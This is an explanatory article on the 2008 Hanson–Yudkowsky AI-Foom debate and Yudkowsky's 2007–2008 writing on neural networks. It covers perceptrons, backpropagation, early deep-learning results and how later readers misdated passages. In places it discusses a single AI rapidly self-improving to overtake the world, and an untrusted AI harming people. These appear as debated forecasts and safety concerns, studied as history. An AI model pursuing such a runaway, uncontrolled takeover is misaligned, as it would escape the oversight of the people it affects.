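# What the 2008 AI-Foom debate and related writing said about neural networks, and what was later read into it

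## What was the 2008 debate, and what could neural networks do then?

The AI-Foom debate was an exchange of blog posts in November and December 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They disagreed about whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. Both wrote on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, and James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. Most people now read the exchange in MIRI's ebook *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

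Since 2022, people have gone back to the debate and to other posts from the same years to see what early AI safety thinkers thought of neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. The debaters wrote little about them. Neural networks appear in none of the ebook's 62 chapter titles, while brain emulation appears in three and Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, appears in one.

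### The argument over foom

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 by describing an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which owns a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

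Hanson then offered the closest real case he knew, that of Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 he showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. His team never came close to taking over anything. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson explained that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a small AI project would be different.

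Yudkowsky's reason was that an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with, which no toolmaker had ever been able to do. On 1 December he defined foom, in terms people still quote, as a fast, local increase in one AI's capability that leaves it far smarter than anything else around. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours. He noted that most critics objected to "fast," while Hanson objected to "local."

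Yudkowsky illustrated this with a bond. An owner who spends the interest each year has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, which is linear growth, y = m·t. An owner who buys more bonds with the interest earns a return that depends on what has already accumulated, dy/dt = m·y, so the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky used these equations to show why a system that feeds its output back into its own design need not follow past trends, though he did not think anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations. He thought such a system would probably either stall or explode. His example of stalling was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that modified some of its own rules of thumb, got a little better at modifying them, and then stopped improving.

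According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, written for Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook, Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky gave more than 10 percent. They agreed on much else, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century.

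### Networks, symbols and scanned brains

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections with adjustable weights. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the products and gives an output that depends on the sum. The simplest version is the perceptron, in which a single layer of weights connects the inputs to an output unit. The output is 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

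There are easy problems that no perceptron can solve. The standard example is XOR, or "exclusive or," where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output must be 0, so t cannot be negative. When only the first input is 1, the output must be 1, so w₁ must exceed t, and likewise w₂ must exceed t. So w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. But when both inputs are 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ cannot exceed t. No choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four cases, so more training cannot help.

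Two extra units between input and output, called a "hidden layer," solve the problem. Both units add up the inputs with weights of 1. Unit A has a threshold of 0.5, so it responds if at least one input is on. Unit B has a threshold of 1.5, so it responds only if both are on. The output unit subtracts B from A.

| Inputs | A (sum above 0.5) | B (sum above 1.5) | Output (A − B above 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
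| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this example a person chose the weights. For a network of any size, a program has to find them, usually by backpropagation. Smooth curves replace the hard thresholds, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. The program runs a training example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and works backward layer by layer to find how the error would change if each weight moved slightly. Suppose raising one weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002. The ratio is 0.2, so the program lowers that weight by a small fraction of 0.2. It adjusts all the weights together in this way, then repeats the process with more examples, often for millions of steps.

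Connectionism is the school of AI that seeks intelligence in trained networks of this kind. Its old rival, nicknamed GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), works with hand-written symbols and rules. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, compared the two in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), during an earlier wave of excitement about neural networks. He wrote that symbolic programs did well in narrow technical domains and at systematic search, but badly in everyday situations, where the rules had endless exceptions. Networks, he wrote, did well at recognizing patterns and retrieving knowledge, but much worse at parsing, causal analysis and reasoning toward a goal. He attributed the networks' slow start partly to their needing more computation and memory than anyone had in the 1960s, an explanation that still holds up. Minsky thought it was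 a mistake to ask which approach was best, and wanted systems that combined them. So by 2008 there was already an old middle position, in which a person could doubt pure connectionism without endorsing pure GOFAI.

Cyc is the largest GOFAI project. After Eurisko, Lenat decided that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little, and he turned to Cyc. His staff enter facts by hand in a logical notation. For instance, they record that Bob works as an engineer by linking a symbol for Bob to a symbol for engineer through a "works-as" relation. An inference engine then chains such facts into proofs. Hanson admired the project, but Yudkowsky thought it almost worthless.

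Whole brain emulation would involve scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer. Hanson, who calls such a model an "em," thought ems were somewhat more likely to come first than directly coded AI, while Yudkowsky expected the reverse. An em would imitate a network of neurons, but nobody would have trained it from scratch, so what Hanson wrote about ems is poor evidence of what he thought about connectionism.

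### The standing of networks in 2006 to 2008

Researchers had known for decades that hidden layers help. But Bengio and LeCun (2007), in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, reported that deep networks rarely appeared in the machine learning literature, and that most neural network research used a single hidden layer because networks with more than two or three were so hard to train. They were hard to train because the error signal tends to fade as it passes back through the layers. The most popular approach to a new problem was to design a clever representation of the data by hand and give it to a standard learning method such as a support vector machine, which compares each new case with selected training examples and adds up the weighted matches.

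Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had just found a way around the obstacle. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) trained a network one layer at a time. The bottom layer learned to model the pixels of an image. They then froze its weights and used its activity as the data for the next layer, and so on, adding the labels at the top. A slower fine-tuning stage adjusted all the layers to one another. The network had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights, and it took about a week to train.

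The test was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In the version of the task that gives the program no knowledge of geometry, so that scrambling the pixels would make no difference, the deep belief network got 1.25 percent of the test images wrong. The best support vector machine got 1.4 percent wrong, a difference of 15 images, and the best ordinary backpropagation networks got about 1.5 percent wrong.

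Backpropagation did better when people built some knowledge of images into the network. Hinton and colleagues list an error of 0.4 percent for a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, after training on slightly distorted copies of the digits. A support vector machine with similar help reached 0.56 percent, and the best hand-coded recognition program reached 0.63 percent. Anyone who followed this literature in 2008 knew that trained networks could beat hand-written rules at reading digits, but not whether they would ever do much more. Hinton's network had about as many adjustable parameters as 0.002 cubic millimeters of mouse cortex, and he and his coauthors suggested that much bigger networks might be necessary to match human shape recognition.

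Researchers who had no neural network of their own to promote found that the methods performed similarly. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Supervised Learning in High Dimensions*, Caruana, Karampatziakis and Yessenalina (2008) tested ten methods on eleven problems, including spam filtering, protein crystallography and predicting where two species of bird would appear. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant typical performance.

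| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random forests (the combined verdict of 500 decision trees) | 1.0102 |
| Neural networks | 1.0039 |
| Boosted trees (decision trees added in sequence to correct earlier errors) | 1.0031 |
| Support vector machines | 1.0031 |

Eight of the ten methods fell within about 2 percent of one another. The neural networks came second overall, though they did not come first or second on any single measure. They had only 8, 16 or 32 hidden units, so the study could show that small networks were competitive but provided no evidence about large ones.

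A few specialists were already confident that deep systems would be needed. In slides from December 2007, LeCun (2007) summed up the mood of a deep learning workshop as the view that complex tasks such as vision, speech and language would eventually need deep hierarchical systems. Two months before the foom debate began, LeCun (2008), in *End-to-End Learning*, told an audience that support vector machines, boosting with simple learners and other shallow methods were useful but "won't take us there." He was right, and anyone who looked for this view in 2008 could have found it. But it was a minority view, held mostly by people who built such networks, and the published results were not yet strong enough that an outsider had to accept it.

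Since then, large, many-layered networks trained by backpropagation have overtaken rival methods in vision, speech and language, and all the leading AI systems of 2026 are built on them. The shift is usually dated to 2012, when AlexNet, a deep convolutional network from Hinton's group, won the ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in photographs. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debaters' predictions, attributes AlexNet's success mainly to hardware. AlexNet's developers wrote their code for graphics processors, which let them train a far larger network than before in about a week.

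### Which passages date from 2008

The ebook contains remarks about neural networks from both before and after AlexNet in 2012, although its title suggests a single debate. The earlier remarks are forecasts, but the later ones are partly responses to events.

| Pages | Text | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3–415 | The debate posts | November and December 2008, except p. 231 (9 February 2010) |
| 419–430 | Two posts on cryonics | 12 December 2008 |
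| 431–492 | Transcript of a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street | 29 June 2011 |
| 493–498 | Hanson, "Debating Yudkowsky" | 3 July 2011 |
| 499–504 | Hanson, "Foom Debate, Again" | 18 February 2013 |
| 505–561 | Sotala's summary | 28 January 2013 |
| 562 onward | Yudkowsky, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" | 2013 |

The stray post on p. 231 compares minds to cities, which improve through many small changes and never through one grand theory. It appears among posts from around the start of December 2008, so a reader who skips the dateline will take it for part of the original exchange.

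Later writers do mix material from different years. The review of the debaters' predictions states that its source spans 2008 to 2013, but it cites most passages by page number alone. One of them is Hanson's observation that most AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to implement "old methods more vigorously." The reviewer counts it heavily in Hanson's favor, as a description of how deep learning took off. The passage is on p. 497, so Hanson wrote it in July 2011, not during the 2008 debate. In support, he cited IBM's Watson computer winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. Hanson still deserves credit for making the observation before AlexNet.

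*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* relies on pp. 601 to 628 to show Yudkowsky's conviction that algorithms matter much more than computing power. The page numbers place those passages in the 2013 report. A remark about chess programs on p. 663 is also from that report, although the reviewer assigns it to the 2011 debate, whose transcript ends on p. 492. The later date does not help Yudkowsky, because by 2013 he could have taken AlexNet into account. The review also quotes his guess that a mind of roughly human ability might run on a desktop computer of the day, or even one from 1996. He did make that guess during the 2008 debate, in a comment on a post of 2 December, and called it a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it.

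Finding a 2013 argument in a 2008 debate is a retrofitted reading, meaning an interpretation that depends on later knowledge or later texts. Omissions from Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook also encourage such readings. According to the foreword, the ebook includes only the authors' comments, with ellipses where text was cut from some of them. Other readers' objections from the time survive only under the original posts. The foreword also mentions minor updates and corrections, so disputes over exact wording have to be checked against the blog. Many of Yudkowsky's most quoted lines about neural networks come from other 2007 and 2008 posts that are not in the ebook, in which he was usually arguing about how to reason, not about foom.

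### Four kinds of claim

Even a correctly dated remark about neural networks can be one of several kinds of claim. A capability claim is about whether a method can produce general intelligence. LeCun's verdict on shallow learning was a capability claim, so the method's later record can confirm or refute it.

An argument claim is a claim that a particular reason for believing in a method is bad, and it leaves open whether the method works. Bengio and LeCun made one in 2007. Theorems show that a support vector machine of the right type can approximate any function, and some researchers concluded that nobody needed anything else. Bengio and LeCun replied that the theorems don't address efficiency, and that the machine might need an impractical number of examples and components. Similarly, a person can reject the inference "the brain is a network, so a network will think" and still expect networks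 to succeed. If a network did succeed, that would not show that the inference was sound.

Safety claims are about whether people could trust or control an AI built by a given method. In the 2000s Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI designed to have, and keep, goals good for people. When Hanson used "unfriendly" in November 2008 for a competitor that dominates all the others, Yudkowsky objected that he meant the word to describe an AI's values and final behavior. In his sense, a mind more powerful than any other could still be Friendly, and a method could fully succeed at producing intelligence but be a terrible way to build a Friendly AI.

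A timing claim is about when a method will succeed. The debaters' shared expectation of machine intelligence within a century is an example, though it isn't about a particular method. Someone can easily be right about capability but wrong about timing, for instance by expecting networks to work eventually but misjudging the date by decades.

AlexNet would refute a 2008 claim that deep networks could never learn to recognize everyday objects, or would need another fifty years to do it, but it has no bearing on a claim from the same year that a mind grown in such a network would be impossible to trust.

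## What did Yudkowsky write about neural networks in 2007 and 2008?

Yudkowsky discussed neural networks in several Overcoming Bias posts between October 2007 and December 2008. He usually brought them up as an example of a real technique that people defended with bad arguments. He also commented on what would and would not work.

### An old idea sold as new

In *The Outside the Box Box*, from October 2007, Yudkowsky complained that people who try to be original usually reach for the same few ideas. As one example, he wrote that everyone outside AI had the same revolutionary proposal for the field. They said that logical AI had failed for decades and that the field needed neural networks, which worked just like the human brain. He added that people had been repeating this for three decades and there was "still no general intelligence."

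Most of this criticizes the arguments made for neural networks. A method doesn't become promising because it sounds rebellious, and a method from the 1970s isn't new. But the jibe about three decades also hints at a claim about what networks can do, since it works only if the lack of results counts against them. A reader objected under the post that networks were already succeeding in many fields, and that the absence of human-level AI didn't condemn them. Three decades also overstates how long most researchers had used backpropagation, which dates from 1974 but didn't become popular until after 1986.

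### Networks as probability calculators

Yudkowsky's most technical post on neural networks is *Neural Categories*, published on 10 February 2008. He imagined a factory that sorts two kinds of object. "Bleggs" are usually blue, egg-shaped and furry, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. "Rubes" are usually red, cubic and smooth, don't glow and contain palladium. The task is to predict an object's unobserved features.

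One possible network links every feature to every other, and the link between two features gets stronger whenever they occur together, following Hebb's rule. When a new object arrives, its known features raise or lower the activation of the unknown ones until the network settles. Yudkowsky described this design with mock excitement, putting double exclamation marks after words like "parallel," and then listed its faults. It may oscillate or take a long time to settle. It also counts evidence twice, because activating "glows" raises the activation of "contains vanadium," which in turn raises the activation of "glows." The number of links also grows quickly, from 10 for five features to 4,950 for a hundred.

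The alternative is to link each feature only to a central unit that stands for "blegg or rube." The network then needs only one link per feature and reaches an answer in a single pass. But some odd patterns become hard to represent, such as red objects that never glow even when they are furry and otherwise like bleggs. Yudkowsky guessed that the brain was closer to this design, though he called neither one biologically realistic.

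Both designs are neural networks, so Yudkowsky was comparing two kinds of network rather than rejecting neural networks altogether. He valued being able to look at a design and tell what it assumes about the world. A commenter who returned to the post years later thought its lesson was still right but its intuitions about networks were dated. The commenter recalled that around 2008 people commonly expected good networks to form neat hierarchical circuits. The very deep networks that succeeded from 2015 onward make only small changes to the data at each layer and make little sense as circuits of that kind.

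On 1 March, in *Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes*, Yudkowsky pointed out that the network with a central unit can be exactly equivalent to naive Bayes, a standard statistical method. Naive Bayes calculates how likely an object is to belong to a category by treating each feature as a separate piece of evidence. It is "naive" because it assumes that the features are independent once the category is known.

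Suppose half of all the objects are bleggs. If 90 percent of bleggs but only 10 percent of rubes are blue, then seeing blue multiplies the odds of a blegg by 9. If 80 percent of bleggs but 20 percent of rubes are furry, fur multiplies the odds by 4. A blue, furry object is therefore a blegg with odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of about 97 percent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

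ln 9 + ln 4 ≈ 2.20 + 1.39 ≈ 3.58

If the central unit has a weight of 2.20 for blue and 1.39 for fur, and it passes their sum, s, through the S-shaped logistic curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the output is 0.97, the same probability as before. Trained networks of the time commonly used this curve, and Yudkowsky suspected it helped explain why they worked so well.

Yudkowsky concluded that any such method, if it works, will have Bayesian structure, even if its inventor says it is beyond logic. This is a capability claim of a sort, but it assumes that some networks work. It is also hard to test, because "Bayesian structure" can mean anything from an exact equivalence like this one to a loose similarity.

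### The voodoo doll

Yudkowsky was much harsher in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, posted on 22 June 2008. He attacked the "Law of Similarity," the magical belief that things which look alike are connected, so that pouring water on the ground will bring rain. His modern example was an AI designer who builds a highly parallel neural network "just like the human brain" and expects it to be intelligent.

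Yudkowsky replied that an artificial neuron resembles a real one about as much as a ball bearing resembles a foot, and that earthworms have neurons too. His main point was that copying one surface feature of the brain doesn't reproduce the rest, and he called the attempt "science by voodoo doll." A computer chip adds because its maker understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would perform it, not because the chip resembles an abacus. An engineer can look for the fault in a chip that gives 2 + 2 = 5, but there is no particular step to fix when a network built on a resemblance fails to think.

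Yudkowsky was mostly criticizing the argument that neural networks would think because they resemble brains, but he also made a claim about what could be built. He wrote that nobody should expect a network to think unless it was as similar to human brains as human brains are to one another. That could just mean that a looser resemblance doesn't prove a network will think. He went further when he challenged network builders to explain, without mentioning the brain, how their algorithm would produce intelligence, and added that nobody would succeed in designing AI unless they could answer. That claim now looks wrong, because developers have since trained networks that write software and prove theorems, and they still cannot explain in any detail how the trained networks do it.

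Readers complained at the time that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man. One asked where to find all the researchers who thought that tossing simulated neurons into a vat would produce a mind. Yudkowsky named Artificial Development, a project that had raised millions of dollars, and said that "neurovoodoo" had been popular in the 1980s. He also wrote that he had nothing but respect for researchers who understood that gradient descent (adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error) was "good for some things but not others," and for those who modeled real neurons to solve specific problems. So he was criticizing people who expected a network to produce a mind because it resembled a brain.

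### "Logical or Connectionist AI?"

On 17 November 2008, five days after Hanson opened the foom debate, Yudkowsky posted *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, his fullest account of connectionism. He said that strangers who heard he worked in AI often asked whether he built neural networks or expert systems (programs made of hand-written rules). He thought the question was a triumph of marketing.

The post begins by recounting that Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1957 and that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out in 1969 that it could not learn XOR. Adding layers doesn't help if every unit's output is proportional to its input. A unit that doubles a number followed by one that triples it is equivalent to one unit that multiplies by six, and whole layers combine into one in the same way. Units with a curved or stepped response avoid this problem, but nobody knew how to train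 a network made of them until backpropagation was introduced in 1974.

Backpropagation took 17 years to invent, but Yudkowsky found it so simple in hindsight that, without knowing the history, he would have guessed a couple of hours, and three days at most. He also wrote that the XOR result killed off neural network research for a decade. Papert gave a more careful version in *One AI or Many?* (1988). He wrote that readers had taken *Perceptrons* as proof that the whole approach was dead. The book had shown serious limits in one-layer networks, though he admitted it had misleadingly suggested that these were the heart of connectionism.

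Yudkowsky's lesson from the 17 years was about when to start work on Friendly AI, not about neural networks. He argued that if even easy mathematics can take that long, people who think AI is 30 years away have no excuse for putting off the theory of Friendly AI. Some readers thought he was predicting superintelligence within 30 years, and another commenter explained that he meant the theory might take that long.

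He then praised what backpropagation could do, writing that it works well in real life on "a wide class of tractable problems." The word "tractable" leaves the hardest problems open. He thought a trained network involved much deeper mathematics than the deduction that Socrates is mortal, and compared the two to Newton and Aristotle. He also called the network more analyzable than a logic program. A person who types "Human(Socrates)" into a logic program has already done the hard work of recognizing a human, where the programmer can't see it. A network does more of that work on the chip, where the programmer can at least look.

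Yudkowsky complained that the people who promoted neural networks had "left out the math." They had presented the networks as rebels in a war of Chaos against Law, or of flexibility against rigid control, instead of explaining the calculus. He saw a neural network as just a system with numbers that a program adjusts in small steps to improve performance. He considered logic a good way to check that conclusions follow from premises, and he thought neither technique stood for anything larger.

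### The lemon glazing fallacy

The sales pitch for neural networks depended on an argument that Yudkowsky named the Lemon Glazing Fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that because all previous attempts at AI failed and all of them lacked lemon glazing, an AI with lemon glazing will succeed. The argument sounds respectable with "neural networks" in place of "lemon glazing", but only because people imagine that logic and neural networks are the only two options.

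Ruling out one approach raises the odds of the others by an amount that depends on how many there are. If exactly one of two equally likely approaches works, ruling out one raises the other's chance from 50 percent to 100 percent. With a hundred approaches, it raises each remaining one's chance from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent. Yudkowsky thought the real list was very long. He said he did expect GOFAI to fail, but because of his own view of intelligence, not because of GOFAI's record.

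He then applied the same standard to networks. They too had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years, he wrote, and he didn't think this fact "licenses any conclusions in particular." This is the post's most important sentence on whether he predicted that networks would fail, because he chose not to make an easy argument against their capabilities that he had hinted at 13 months earlier.

The principle behind his refusal is too strong. He wrote that a thousand failed programs in Prolog, a logic programming language, were not even suggestive evidence against GOFAI. If a success would have been evidence for a method, a failure must be some evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the attempts gave the method a fair chance. The networks of 2008 were tiny, so their failure to think was very weak evidence. Yudkowsky was right not to hold the 30 years against networks,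 but their small size was a better reason than the one he gave.

### Systems that belong to neither camp

Much of the rest of the post gives examples that don't fit the supposed choice between logic and neural networks. Bayesian networks, which represent how some events make others more or less likely, are parallel and distributed like neural networks, but their correctness follows from the axioms of probability. Yudkowsky insisted that they were not a compromise between the two schools. He also mocked people who thought combining logic with neural networks was a daring step. Those people would have included Minsky, who had long wanted systems that combined the two.

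Yudkowsky also gave the example of a robot he had seen in a presentation at the Redwood Neuroscience Institute. It started out walking and learned to run in about a minute, controlled by a network of about 20 neurons. The builders had modeled the network on detailed biological study, and each neuron had its own name and equation. Yudkowsky openly admired it as a network whose makers understood every part, and he stressed that it looked almost nothing like the ones people trained with backpropagation.

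The last example was Google's translation software. Someone at a conference had told Yudkowsky that it was a triumph for the Chaos side, because it translated Arabic even though nobody on the team spoke the language. He replied that this was no stranger than Deep Blue's programmers being poor chess players. He then asked Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who said that the team had started with an actual Bayesian calculation and then taken a couple of steps away from it. Yudkowsky remarked that even the original calculation probably wasn't strictly Bayesian, since it would have assumed that things were independent when they weren't.

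Google began replacing that system with a neural network in 2016. Yudkowsky's reply still holds, since a team that doesn't speak Arabic can understand its training method. But the newer system's developers understood less about how their program arrived at a given sentence, and his example doesn't address that difference.

One commenter agreed with Yudkowsky on the technical history but thought he had missed a cultural divide. The commenter wrote that AI researchers in the 1980s didn't learn continuous mathematics and didn't want to see it in their papers, while neural networks represented a whole approach to computing with continuous quantities. The two camps were separate cultures, even if they weren't the only two options. This correction is fair, and it may also help to explain the 17 years.

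Readers who came to the post before deep learning became dominant seem to have understood it as arguing that the choice between logical and connectionist AI was a false one. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?*, reposted it with a summary from the LessWrong wiki that described the two schools as only two designs out of many. The summary contains no prediction that networks would fail.

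### "No fan of neurons"

The line that sounds most like a rejection of neural networks comes from a commenter signing as Marvin Minsky, who accused Yudkowsky of having been "sucked in by propaganda" in their favor. The commenter granted that networks trained by backpropagation could recognize many useful patterns, but said they could not learn some other important ones. For instance, a network without loops could not tell whether an image showed one connected object or several unless it had roughly as many layers as the image had points. The commenter added that connectionists kept quiet about such failures, perhaps for fear of losing their investors.

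It is unclear whether the account was Minsky's, though the complaint is consistent with what Minsky had published about the limits of networks. The commenter admitted having no decent proof of the claim about layers, and the claim is wrong. Given a record of which lit points touch, two layers of threshold units can find every pair joined by a path of up to two steps, by checking whether some third point touches both. Each further pair of layers doubles the maximum path length. Twenty doublings cover a million points, so about 40 layers are enough. Nobody would train such a network, because each doubling would need around 10¹⁸ units. The commenter may well have been right that the networks of 2008 couldn't do the task, but the number of layers was not the obstacle.

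Yudkowsky answered that he had never said backpropagation invalidated the book *Perceptrons*. He said he wouldn't be too surprised if nobody had trained a network to recognize connected shapes, because connectedness is a property of the whole image and most networks detected local features. He also wrote that the XOR proof didn't need extending to perceptrons with several layers, because a stack of linear layers is still linear. This was a slip, since units with thresholds are not linear. He added, "I'm no fan of neurons; this may be clearer from other posts."

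He made the remark to assure a critic of neural networks that he was not an advocate for them. It expresses dislike without giving a reason, so nobody can score it as a forecast. But he believed his other posts made the dislike plain, and a reader of the voodoo doll passage would have agreed.

### Is the brain evidence?

Yudkowsky returned to the comparison with the brain on 18 November, in *Failure By Analogy*. He asked whether neural networks' resemblance to the brain had made it reasonable to have high hopes for them, and answered that one could just as well compare them to an earthworm's brain. He wrote that a network trained by backpropagation shared only "the spiderwebby look" with biology.

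He also suggested that resembling a brain might not matter. Perhaps, he wrote, brains work well because natural selection has been improving their design for so long, and they consist of neurons only because evolution had no way to invent transistors. He compared network enthusiasts to the inventors who built machines with flapping wings because birds flap theirs. An airplane, he argued, would fly just as well if no bird had ever existed. He conceded that the Wright brothers looked at birds, but he was fairly confident that birds did not appear in their final calculations.

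Yudkowsky was right that it doesn't follow from brains being networks that think that another network will think, just as it doesn't follow that everything with wings can fly. He proposed testing such arguments by asking how shocked you could justifiably be if reality replied, "So what?" You could be very shocked if Mercury turned up in the orbit of Mars, because a precise and well-tested theory had ruled it out, but you would have no right to be shocked if house prices fell after rising for 20 years. The hope that a network will think because brains do is closer to a forecast that house prices will keep rising.

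However, an argument can fall short of proof and still provide evidence. Hanson asked in the comments whether Yudkowsky was "just saying 'prefer better analogies,'" and said that anyone trying to predict something would be a fool not to look for similar things, or to expect too much from them. Another commenter called analogies great generators of guesses, which then need separate checking. The Wrights are a good example. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings in a similar way. Watching birds had suggested what to try, though the brothers still had to test it.

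The brain showed that a very large network of slow units could support general intelligence, and that it could learn much of what it knew by changing its connections. In 2008 no rival method had a working example of general intelligence. The brain couldn't show that simplified artificial units would be good enough, or that backpropagation would find the right weights, but it was a reason to give neural networks better odds than an arbitrary entry on a long list of AI techniques. Yudkowsky leaves this reason out of his argument.

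The earthworm example doesn't negate this evidence. Worms and people both have neurons, but people have vastly more, arranged differently, which if anything suggests trying bigger and better-organized networks. Someone who took the comparison with the brain seriously would not have expected the networks of 2008 to think, because they were far too small.

Natural selection doesn't clearly count against networks either. If brains owe their abilities to a long process of small improvements, training a network is also such a process. Yudkowsky gave no reason to expect backpropagation to be a much weaker designer than evolution, which he called a "blind idiot god" in the same post, and his argument needed one.

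A commenter pointed out that simulations of the retina and the auditory cortex had behaved as expected, and argued that a simulation of a whole brain should therefore be intelligent. Yudkowsky agreed that such a project would eventually succeed, even if nobody understood the brain at a higher level, provided its creators were willing to run flawed copies and debug them. But he doubted that anyone had yet reproduced a useful function of the brain by modeling individual neurons accurately without understanding the whole circuit, and said he was "willing to be corrected." Both claims are about what copying real neurons can achieve, so we can't infer from them what he expected from backpropagation.

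### Systems that nobody understands

In a sequel the same day, *Failure By Affective Analogy*, Yudkowsky criticized people who promoted neural networks with pleasant words, such as calling them decentralized like democracies. He blamed this style of reasoning for the long string of broken promises about AI. As a remedy, he proposed the rule "if I don't know that my AI design will work, it won't," meaning that one should expect nothing good from an AI system without a good idea of how specifically it would happen.

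This is a sensible discipline for someone tempted to overpromise. But Yudkowsky also wrote that a design will fail if its builder merely hopes it will work. Taken literally, that is a claim about what every method can do, including neural networks, and it is false. The people who built the first successful deep networks had reasons for optimism, but they did not know beforehand that their designs would work. Yudkowsky said the rule needed various caveats, but the only one he spelled out was that nobody can be sure a search will succeed before running it. When LessWrong reposted a later essay in the series, a commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* objected that machine learning routinely produced algorithms that people didn't understand but that worked and outperformed other methods.

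That later essay, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, dates from 7 December 2008 and begins on p. 344 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's ebook. It opens with a conversation Yudkowsky remembered having with a man outside the field, though he said he had also heard pieces of it from AI professionals. The man asks whether Yudkowsky is using neural networks, and Yudkowsky answers "emphatically not." The man protests that networks are wonderful because they solve problems and nobody has any idea how. Yudkowsky replies that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it cannot be what makes the network work, and that not knowing how your own AI works is bad.

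The man then says that intelligence is too hard to understand, so people will have to build it without understanding it. Yudkowsky answers that even if they could, they would have no grounds for predicting a good outcome, and that for all they knew, the AI would slaughter orphans. When the man suggests copying the brain neuron by neuron, Yudkowsky says that it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know about flight is that birds somehow do it, and that you need the concept of lift.

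Yudkowsky's "emphatically not" describes his own plans and is not a forecast of what networks could do for anyone else. His reply about ignorance is a claim about an argument, and he didn't dispute that networks solve problems. His line about the orphans is a claim about safety. He supposes there that people could build an intelligent system they didn't understand, and he is concerned with what might happen if they succeeded.

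Yudkowsky disliked neural networks, but not machine learning in general. A reader commented that the serious researchers had moved on from neural networks to statistical learning, the broader study of how to find patterns in data. Yudkowsky agreed that much of the field had come a long way, and called statistical learning "cool." He liked that its practitioners could often say what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits.

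## What did the record say about emergence and brute force?

Yudkowsky's complaint about AI that nobody understands goes back to *The Futility of Emergence*, an August 2007 post in which he criticized people who explain intelligence by calling it "emergent." By the usual definition, an emergent phenomenon arises from the interaction of many simpler parts. Yudkowsky pointed out that this describes everything larger than a quark, so calling a market crash emergent does almost nothing to explain it.

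Yudkowsky objected to using "emergence" as a complete explanation. He accepted the verb in a claim such as gravity emerging from the curvature of spacetime, because general relativity is a detailed model that people can test. But he wrote that after being told intelligence is emergent, "you can make no new predictions." He suggested deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical," and checking whether the sentence lost anything.

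Many readers thought a sentence did lose something when the word "emergent" was removed. One pointed out that people used to think a queen controlled the bee colony, and that calling the colony's behavior emergent denies this. Yudkowsky challenged them to name something that wasn't emergent. Another reader offered a hydrogen atom, which has only two parts, and contrasted it with a liquid, which needs a great many molecules. *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a later post on LessWrong, likewise argues that "consciousness is an emergent phenomenon" tells people more than "consciousness is a phenomenon."

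These critics were right that the word "emergence" carries some information, but knowing that intelligence has no central controller doesn't tell anyone how to build it. A commenter on *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence* recalled telling people that calling a brain process emergent was "correct, but unhelpful," which is close to what Yudkowsky meant. Yudkowsky's claim was about an argument. He took it for granted that minds arise from simple parts, so the post isn't evidence that he thought a large network would never produce a mind.

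### Emergent abilities in large models

Since 2022, researchers have used "emergent" more narrowly, for an ability that smaller language models lack, larger ones have, and nobody could have predicted from the smaller models' results. This definition excludes abilities that improve steadily with size.

Some of the suddenness comes from how people score the tests, which can make gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 60 percent of the time will score about 0.6 percent (0.6¹⁰). At 80 percent per digit it will score 11 percent, and at 95 percent it will score 60 percent.

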